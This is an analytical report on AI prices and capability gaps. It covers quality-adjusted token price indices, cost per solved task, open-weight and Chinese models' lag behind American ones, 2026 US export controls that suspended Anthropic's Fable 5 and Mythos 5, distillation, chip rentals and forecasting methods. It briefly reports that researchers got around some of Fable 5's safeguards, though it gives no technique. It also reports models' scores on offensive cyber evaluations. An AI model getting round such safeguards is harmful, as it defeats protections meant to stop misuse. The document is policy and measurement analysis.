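Suppose an old model costs $2 per million tokens and a new one, one standard deviation more capable, also costs $2. At a β of 0.56, the median in Zhu's main estimate, a model that much better would normally cost $3.50, which is e^0.56 (about 1.75) times as much. The new model is therefore 43% cheaper after adjusting for quality, but the matched-model index would show no change.

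Zhu's main estimate is that the average price adjusted for capability fell by 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from better models, since the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms while the gain in average capability was worth 0.58.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the study reported a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

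The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Zhu refitted the scale without those six. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the index fell much more slowly. How much more slowly depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability:

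| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, six removed | Difference in logarithms | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| Correct for it with regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Draw many plausible capabilities (main estimate) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1.19 |

A ratio of 1.67 means that if two indices started at the same level, one would be 67% higher than the other after one year. The difference in the last row could be due to chance.

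The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on the value of the gap between models as well as their order. When uncertainty is ignored, removing the six benchmarks cuts the median β from 1.00 to 0.48. The new model in the example still ranks above the old one, but it counts as 63% cheaper with the first value and 38% cheaper with the second. An index publisher should therefore check the distances between models rather than rely on a stable leaderboard.

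The published estimates of falling prices measure different things:

| Source | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a constant score | About 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, across the market | 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold |

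Zhu's figures are lower than Epoch AI's partly because the index counts every model on sale, including expensive ones that few people may use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a similar index fell about sevenfold, and about 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models that people used most. But following only the cheapest models still gives a lower figure than Epoch AI's. Among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, the lowest token price fell only 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's larger figure may also reflect models that need fewer tokens per question, or small models that do unusually well on particular tests. Zhu couldn't test these explanations because the data on cost per task covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as cheapest at some level.

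### Why the price per token misleads

A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, science and programming. In 32% of the pairs of models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more to run, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

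The cost of running even one model on one question is hard to predict. Zou found that the number of thinking tokens, which a model produces while working out its answer, could vary by a factor of 9.7 between runs. A fair comparison therefore needs repeated runs, and a buyer with a strict budget needs to know the range of costs as well as the average.

A price cut can also fail to make a model cheaper to use. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a 75% cut to its charge for storing text that a model will reuse with Claude Fable 5.1. But the average cost of a task in the Artificial Analysis index rose from $3.14 with Fable 5 to $3.69 with Fable 5.1, because the newer model's reasoning and answers cost much more.

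There is often no single token price to compare in the first place. CAISI lists three for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller OpenAI model it chose for comparison:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input that the model reads again | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If both models use the same number of tokens, V4 Pro costs about 18% less on a task with 10,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 of output. It costs more than twice as much on a task with 200,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output. V4 Pro compares best on cost in long agentic tasks, where the model processes the same material again at every step.

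### Cost per solved task

CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. The two have similar overall capability, with V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. The comparison leaves out PortBench, because the method couldn't handle its partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

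The British institute AISI found much larger differences. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares pairs of models by their average cost on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $6.12.

The two institutes compared V4 Pro with different models, so their results don't conflict. AISI chose Opus 4.5, a flagship model that performed about as well on these tasks, while CAISI looked for an American model with a similar price. A buyer who needs only V4 Pro's level of ability would not normally pay for Opus. CAISI's comparison is therefore closer to this buyer's choice, and it shows a modest price difference.

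AISI's figures also assume that users pay the developers' advertised prices. A simulated attack on a computer network that used 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro's cost works out to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, which is below even the price CAISI had listed for its stored input. Nearly all the tokens were probably stored input, and DeepSeek had probably cut that price since. Someone who runs V4 Pro through another company, as AISI did, might not get a price that low. V4 Pro also got less far through the attack than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

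Neither institute's cost per task includes failed attempts. Suppose model X costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 20% of tasks, while model Y costs $0.30 and solves 90%. On tasks that both solve, X looks three times cheaper. But X costs $0.50 for each task it solves and Y costs $0.33:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

Restricting the comparison to shared successes stops a model from looking cheap because it solved only the easy tasks. But the comparison then covers only tasks that all the models solved, so readers should also look at the success rates. Someone also has to find the failures. In another comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira argues that the price of finished work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, and so should fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

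### How the frontier gets more expensive while everything else gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, over the same period in which fixed scores became 5 to 10 times cheaper. In this invented example, every level of performance becomes ten times cheaper each year, but each new record costs three times as much as the last:

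| Cost per task | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Level B | not available | $3 | $0.30 |
| Level C | not available | not available | $9 |
| Best available model | $1 | $3 | $9 |

A buyer who always wants the best model pays nine times as much in 2026 as in 2024, while one who is satisfied with level A pays a hundredth as much. A buyer who can spend at most $1 per task has to stay at level A in 2025 and reaches level B in 2026, so they move up one level in two years instead of two levels.

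Progress also looks slower at a fixed cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond with and without an adjustment for cost. A year's progress would raise a score of 50% to about 79% without the adjustment and to 66% with it. The adjustment made less difference on competition mathematics and software repair. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning raised scores on those tests without directly increasing the cost of running the models.

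Part of the rising cost comes from harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that newly solvable tasks often need more steps, and the user pays for every step every time the task is run. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. On this view, a task costs more mainly because it replaces more hours of human work. If the 3% covers a single attempt, a success costs about 6% of the human cost, since half the attempts fail, and checking the work would add more.

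### Behind on capability, ahead on price

Each price has its own frontier, so a country or company can trail among the most capable models but lead among cheaper ones. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models had the best GPQA Diamond scores at most low and middle prices, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. Similarly, V4 Pro is eight months behind the best American models in CAISI's tests but is often the cheapest model at its level of ability.

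A price difference can also be expressed in months:

price lead in months = 12 × ln(price ratio) / ln(yearly fall)

If the price of a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold a year, V4 Pro's best result against GPT-5.4 mini (53% cheaper) is a lead of about three and a half months, and its worst (41% more expensive) is a lag of about a month and a half. If the price falls fivefold a year, the lead is about five and a half months and the lag about two and a half. These figures can't be subtracted from the eight-month capability lag, because they estimate how long GPT-5.4 mini's price might take to match V4 Pro's, while the capability lag measures how long ago American models were as capable as V4 Pro.

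American companies divide the market in a similar way. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61. Fable 5.1 cost at least three times as much per task. OpenAI was therefore ahead for any buyer whose work Sol could already do, while those who needed the extra five points were better served by Anthropic.

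## Accounting for open release, legal limits and regional access

Comparing two models' prices assumes that the buyer can get both. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, no customer could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. There are therefore three different frontiers: the best model that exists, the best one on sale anywhere, and the best one that people in a given country may use.

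The third frontier can fall, unlike a record of the best performance ever reached. How far it falls depends on the alternatives still available. In Epoch AI's September data, Fable 5 was less than one ECI point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which the order didn't cover, so by that measure a customer willing to switch companies lost very little.

### Open weights

Open-weight models limit how much access people can lose. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, even under a government order. AISI points out that this also makes the risks permanent, because the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or ban those who misuse it.

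In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

The two averages, four months and 8 points, are hard to reconcile, because at the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. The scores behind the averages also suggest that the leading open model lags by more than four months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after the release of Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 in the same data. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate, but K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag could be much shorter or longer.

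AISI's July 2026 study, which covered only cybersecurity, put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks, within the headline range of four to seven months. On the main long task it was more than seven months behind, because it was beaten by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already below the frontier. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

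AISI calls the lag a preparation time because people who defend computer networks can use the best closed models for some months before anyone can download something similar. But the study compares open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the large jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in April. Open developers took four to seven months to match those earlier models, and AISI warns that this doesn't predict how long they will take to match the later ones. The estimate may also be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

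An open-weight model can have two release dates, one for the announcement and one for the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, but AISI was still waiting for the weights, which the company had promised for the end of the month. K3 was a closed model until then, so dating it by the announcement understates the open–closed gap by about two weeks.

### Why the open–closed gap is not the gap between countries

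Most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so people often use one gap as a stand-in for the other. Epoch AI's data from May include models in all four groups:

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025): 140.8 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026): 159.4 |
| China | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026): 151.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026): 149.1 |

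In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led K2.6 by 7.8 points. This was both the open–closed gap and the gap between the United States and China, but only because GPT-5.5 Pro was the best closed model and the best American one, while K2.6 was the best open model and the best Chinese one. The open–closed gap would disappear if OpenAI published the weights of GPT-5.5 Pro, and it would be larger if Moonshot AI had kept K2.6 closed, but China's lag would be the same in either case.

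Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, long a major publisher of open weights, now sells its larger Qwen 4 model only as a closed service. If other Chinese developers follow, open models could fall further behind closed ones while China keeps pace. Among small models that people can run on their own machines, an American developer has already caught up with Alibaba. Its Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B both score 20 on the Artificial Analysis index.

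### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

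Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and reports that a US official confirmed it.

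The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could produce the same results, and that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of the public account of the technical dispute therefore comes from Anthropic.

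| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Open to a few partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | US government lifts the controls; other partners still waiting |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for approved users |

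The government attached conditions when it lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic agrees to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick also wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

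Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added a filter that stops the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Some coding scores from Fable 5's first three days may therefore no longer reflect what users get, so evaluators who tested it then should test it again.

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Sobhan reports that the company limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request, which delayed the full public launch. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about two weeks later, on 9 July.

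GLM-5.2 was spreading quickly while the Anthropic models were off. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes a security researcher who worries that restricting the best American models leaves defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new attacks. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The open–closed gap measures how much a European company would lose if the United States cut off every closed American model and the company had to rely on downloaded ones.

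### From chip controls to Chinese release dates

The June order limited who could use finished models. Other American measures target the computing power and training data that Chinese developers need to build new models, and may therefore change which models exist.

Exporting Nvidia's H100 chips to China has required a US licence since 2022, but Chinese companies found they could rent similar chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The legality of these rentals is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, now holds that its rules have barred them since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*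 (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the controls did not cover providing computing power as a service.

In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule aimed at these rentals, and it took effect on 19 November. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is now required when a data centre anywhere gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly what 750 H100s provide. Some operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

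The second pressure is on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation and limits on rented computing should act at different speeds. Limits on distillation affect the later stages of training, and so the smaller updates that developers release between flagship models. Limits on rented computing mainly affect pretraining, so they should affect the next generation of flagship models most.

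So far, there is little evidence of actual delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from 26 November, relies on anonymous sources. Two said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so. One said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

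The timing supports this explanation. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule one week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had almost three months to get licences. Tom's Hardware cites the same Reuters report but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, a stronger claim than Reuters' source made.

For Moonshot AI, the delay is still a prediction. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One person told Reuters that this six-month interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing. A one-year interval would put K4 around the middle of 2027. If nothing better came out in the meantime, K3's lag on the ECI would grow to 10 to 11 months by the end of a six-month interval, or 16 to 17 months by the end of a twelve-month one. Moonshot has already released K3.1 Pro, and other Chinese companies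 release models too, so China's lag should stay well below that.

Computing power alone is a poor predictor of how far one country's AI models lag behind another's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Rented chips and distillation may both help explain the short lag.

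There is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Evidence about the scale comes mostly from American companies. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges linked to several Chinese developers.

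None of these counts measures how many months of progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to changes in the model's design.

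The only estimate of distillation's effect in months is third-hand. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean summary of a report in The Information, cites one source on an internal estimate at DeepSeek. According to that estimate, the gap could grow from 3–6 months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely, which implies that distillation narrows it by three to six months. But a complete block looks unlikely, because Chinese developers have turned to other companies' models, as The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported on 3 December.

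tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. If the second part is large, Chinese progress depends partly on which American models are available to learn from. A developer that holds back its best model may then slow its Chinese rivals as well as its own customers. The size of that effect is unknown, since nobody has measured the two parts separately.

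### Documented delays and their stated reasons

Law can also restrict open-weight models, since a licence may forbid people from using a model they can download. In September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 did not allow people and companies based in the European Union to use the versions that read images. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation. The GovAI study mentioned at the start documents more such cases in the EU and UK.

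| Model | Who had to wait | Stated reason | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls | US government and Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Foreign partners, 12 June to at least 30 June 2026 | US export controls | US government and Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | The public, from late June 2026 for about two weeks | Request from the US government | OpenAI |
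| Llama 3.2 (image versions) | The European Union, from September 2024 | European regulation | Meta |
| DeepSeek's next model | Everyone, as of August 2025 | Failed training on Huawei chips | Press reports |
| GLM-5.5 | Everyone, from November 2026 | Safeguards against distillation, in part | One anonymous source |

The DeepSeek case comes from Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), which also reports that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's technology. The stated cause of the delay is technical, but government policy on both sides influenced which chips DeepSeek tried.

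### Reporting an access lag

A delay to one model doesn't show how far behind a country's users are, because they may have another model that is just as good. An access lag compares levels of capability instead:

access lag in country j at date t = t − (date when a model on sale anywhere first matched the best model that people in j may use at t)

Suppose a hospital may only run models on its own computers. On 23 April 2026, it could not use GPT-5.5 Pro, and its best option was Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, so the hospital's access lag was at least five months. For users limited to open weights, the access lag is the same as the open–closed lag.

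To report such a lag for a jurisdiction, an analyst could work as follows:

1. State who the users are. A country's residents, its companies and its citizens abroad can have different rights, and the June order depended on nationality rather than location.
2. For each leading model, record when it first went on sale anywhere, when people in the jurisdiction could first use it, and any dates when access stopped and resumed.
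3. List features separately. A model may be available for text but not for images or live video, and its safeguards may differ between places.
4. Find the best model available in the jurisdiction and calculate the lag with scores from one version of one index.
5. For a model that still hasn't arrived, report the wait so far as a minimum. On 30 June, foreign partners had been without Mythos 5 for at least 18 days. Leaving them out would make the average wait too short.
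6. Give the stated reason for each delay, and say who stated it.

By this procedure, the US government's order created no access lag between the United States and other countries for Fable 5. Although the government aimed the order at foreigners, Americans lost and regained the model on the same days as everyone else. The order did create a lag for Mythos 5, because the government let some American organisations regain access first.

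Lawful access can also differ from actual use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* cites national security as the reason for withholding commercial access from some customers, yet the company attributes more than 13 million exchanges with its models to the Chinese developer MiniMax. Figures for lawful access therefore understate the access that determined users can get.

### Telling law, commercial choice and capability apart

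The evidence that a legal restriction delayed a product is strongest when the delay ends with the restriction. Fable 5 came back one day after the US government lifted its controls, so there is little doubt that the controls had kept it off the market. The evidence is also stronger if a dated order names the product, or if every company with a similar product delays it in the same place.

A product's absence from a country is more likely to be a commercial choice if rivals sell a comparable one there under the same laws. The company may still blame regulation, and it may be partly right, because complying can cost more than a small market is worth. Citing national security doesn't settle whether the limit is legal or commercial, since the phrase can refer to a legal duty or to the company's own policy.

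A lack of capability usually delays a model everywhere, including in the developer's home market, and the developer may offer a smaller model in the meantime. GLM-5.5 fits this pattern. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the missing GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. But a rule that deprives a developer of chips or data produces the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't establish whether the original cause was legal or technical.

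Comparing developers may help, because the November rule doesn't affect them all equally. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If the rule matters most, Moonshot's and Alibaba's flagships should slip further than the others in 2027. If all four slip by similar amounts, safeguards against distillation become a more likely explanation, although trouble with Huawei's chips could also delay Z.ai and DeepSeek and so hide the rule's effect.

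## Forecasting with several frontiers

If Moonshot AI's next flagship comes out six months late, a forecast of the best model anywhere won't change, but a forecast of the best model people can download will. Most published forecasts extend a single trend line for the best model anywhere, and leave readers to work out when people who aren't the leading lab's customers will have the same ability.

### Extending one line

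*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts progress by extending a line fitted to record-setting models. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach about 4.4 units in October 2028. That is a rise of 1.65 units over three years, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The paper translates this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval comes from applying slopes of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for three years from GPT-5's score. These are weeks of 168 hours, so the interval is about 11 to 125 weeks of work for someone who works 40 hours a week. The interval excludes uncertainty in the conversion formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most. In that formula, a tenth of a unit of capability changes the horizon by 45%, and exactly 4.4 units gives 11 weeks instead of 17.

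The forecast was close in its first year. The line passes through 3.3 units in October 2026, which is about 165.5 on the ECI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166. The forecast of time horizons is harder to check, because 3.3 units corresponds to 33 hours and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

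An earlier forecast, made at the start of September 2024 just before the first reasoning models, would have done slightly worse. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it was the least favorable one for their method, and the trend extended from it fell a little below what models achieved over the next year. A straight line contains no information about what drives progress, so it can't predict a new training method, a shortage of computing power or AI systems that speed up research.

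### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon they could detect a sudden acceleration using their scale. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose rate of improvement doubled in a chosen year, estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, and fitted two straight lines to the estimates, letting the program choose the date where the lines meet. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

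With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

False alarms are the method's main weakness. In simulations, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the pace had doubled, and the method always detected a doubling, only 23% of its alarms would be real at the average rate. The method can also narrowly miss a speed-up. The April 2024 speed-up was 1.95-fold, below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues were using, so it would not have counted as a detection.

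They therefore recommend combining the method with other evidence. Todd took a similar approach in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised the question of whether progress had sped up again. Besides benchmarks, he looked at AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Revenue was accelerating, mostly because of Anthropic, and computing prices might have been rising. Researchers' productivity had increased, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

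### Adding a lag and a price

A forecast for a particular group of users can be built from three parts:

date = T + L + W

T is the date when the best model anywhere can do the task. L is the lag of the group that matters, such as people who can use only open-weight models. W is the wait for the price to fall far enough, in months:

W = 12 × ln(p₀/p*) / ln(r)

Here p₀ is the price when the group first gets a capable model, p* is the most the user will pay, and r is the factor by which the price falls each year. If p₀ is already below p*, the wait is zero.

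Consider again the hospital that may run models only on its own computers. Suppose it wants a model to check patient files, the task requires an ECI score of 175, and the hospital can spend $0.50 per file.

1. **Forecast the leader.** Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended at 14 points a year, reaches 175 in May 2027. Its 90% interval for the score of the next record-setting model, extended in the same way, puts the date between about December 2026 and September 2027.
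2. **Add the lag.** Published estimates for open-weight models are mostly between four and seven months. Six months, with a range of three months either way, allows for some surprises.
3. **Add the wait for the price.** If the first adequate open model costs $2 a file and prices fall 13-fold a year, the cost reaches $0.50 after 6.5 months. With a fivefold yearly fall it would take about ten months, and with the 75-fold fall typical of newly reached levels, about four.

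| Step | Central estimate | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best model anywhere reaches 175 | May 2027 | 4.5 months either way |
| Open-weight lag | 6 months | 3 months either way |
| Cost falls from $2 to $0.50 | 6.5 months | 3 months either way |
| Hospital can use such a model | May 2028 | 6 months either way |

The central estimate is a year later than the single trend implies. The last range combines the other three as √(4.5² + 3² + 3²), or 6.2 months. Adding them would give 10.5 months, but the three steps are unlikely to all be off by that much in the same direction. The square-root formula assumes that the steps are independent and roughly symmetrical. If they aren't, a forecaster can have a computer draw a value for each step from its distribution, with whatever dependence between steps seems likely, add the values, and repeat this many thousands of times.

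The starting price must be the price when the open model arrives, not the leader's price at launch, because prices also fall during the lag and using the launch price would count some of the same months twice. For a customer who can buy the leading model at any price, L and W are both zero. For the leading developer's own staff, L is negative if T is a public release date, because they can use the model before that date.

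T should also come from the frontier for the task in question. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. A software forecast would therefore start slightly too low if it used Astra's general score of 166, and three points too low, or about two and a half months behind, if it used Astra's software score. The slope has to come from other evidence, because Epoch AI scales these versions to rise at the same overall pace.

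### A test on cyber capability

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large gains in cyber capability. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, the range AISI had measured on earlier models, one would match them between August and November. The forecast adds almost no time for prices to fall, since a simulated network attack with an open model already cost less than $50.

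UK AISI and CAISI's joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came in July, before this window opened, so it can't show whether the forecast was right. It does show how far open models still had to go. In the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, six more than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most capable open model in June. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

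GLM-5.2 and K3 came out exactly a month apart, so the record for open models was rising by eight percentage points a month on one test and six steps a month on the other. These are the dates on which open models would match American ones if they continued at that rate:

| American models to match | Their result | K3's result | Date of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ExploitBench | 41% | 32% | August 2026 |
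| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench | 57% | 32% | October 2026 |
| Leading models in July, ExploitBench | 76% | 32% | End of December 2026 |
| Leading models in July, network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | September 2026 |

The first two dates fall inside the forecast window, but two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend. Later steps may also be harder than earlier ones, and K3 had not yet achieved the last step on ExploitBench, full control of the target. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from a separate evaluation in which GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so differences of a few points could come from the setup.

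By early December the window had closed, and the indirect evidence on whether an open model had met the target was mixed. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity, which would put a match with April's models in October or November, near the end of the window. Kimi K3.1 Pro had also outscored every closed model on a test of command-line work, which network attacks require. Neither result shows that an open model equalled Mythos Preview at writing exploits. To establish that, someone would have to run K3.1 Pro on the two tests already run on K3.

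"Parity" is ambiguous here because the leading models kept improving. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An open model that reached 57% in October would have matched the April frontier while trailing the current one by 43 points. The comparison with April matters for deciding when a known danger becomes widely available, while the comparison with the current frontier matters for whether defenders with the best closed models still have an advantage. A forecast should specify which comparison it uses and the test and score that would settle it.

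### Why a lag may not stay constant

A jump like the one in April can lengthen the followers' lag. Suppose the leader and its followers both gain 14 ECI points a year, with the followers six months behind, and the leader then gains an extra seven points in one release. If the followers keep their old pace, they will need 12 months to reach the leader's new level. If they can quickly copy whatever caused the jump, the lag will return to six months.

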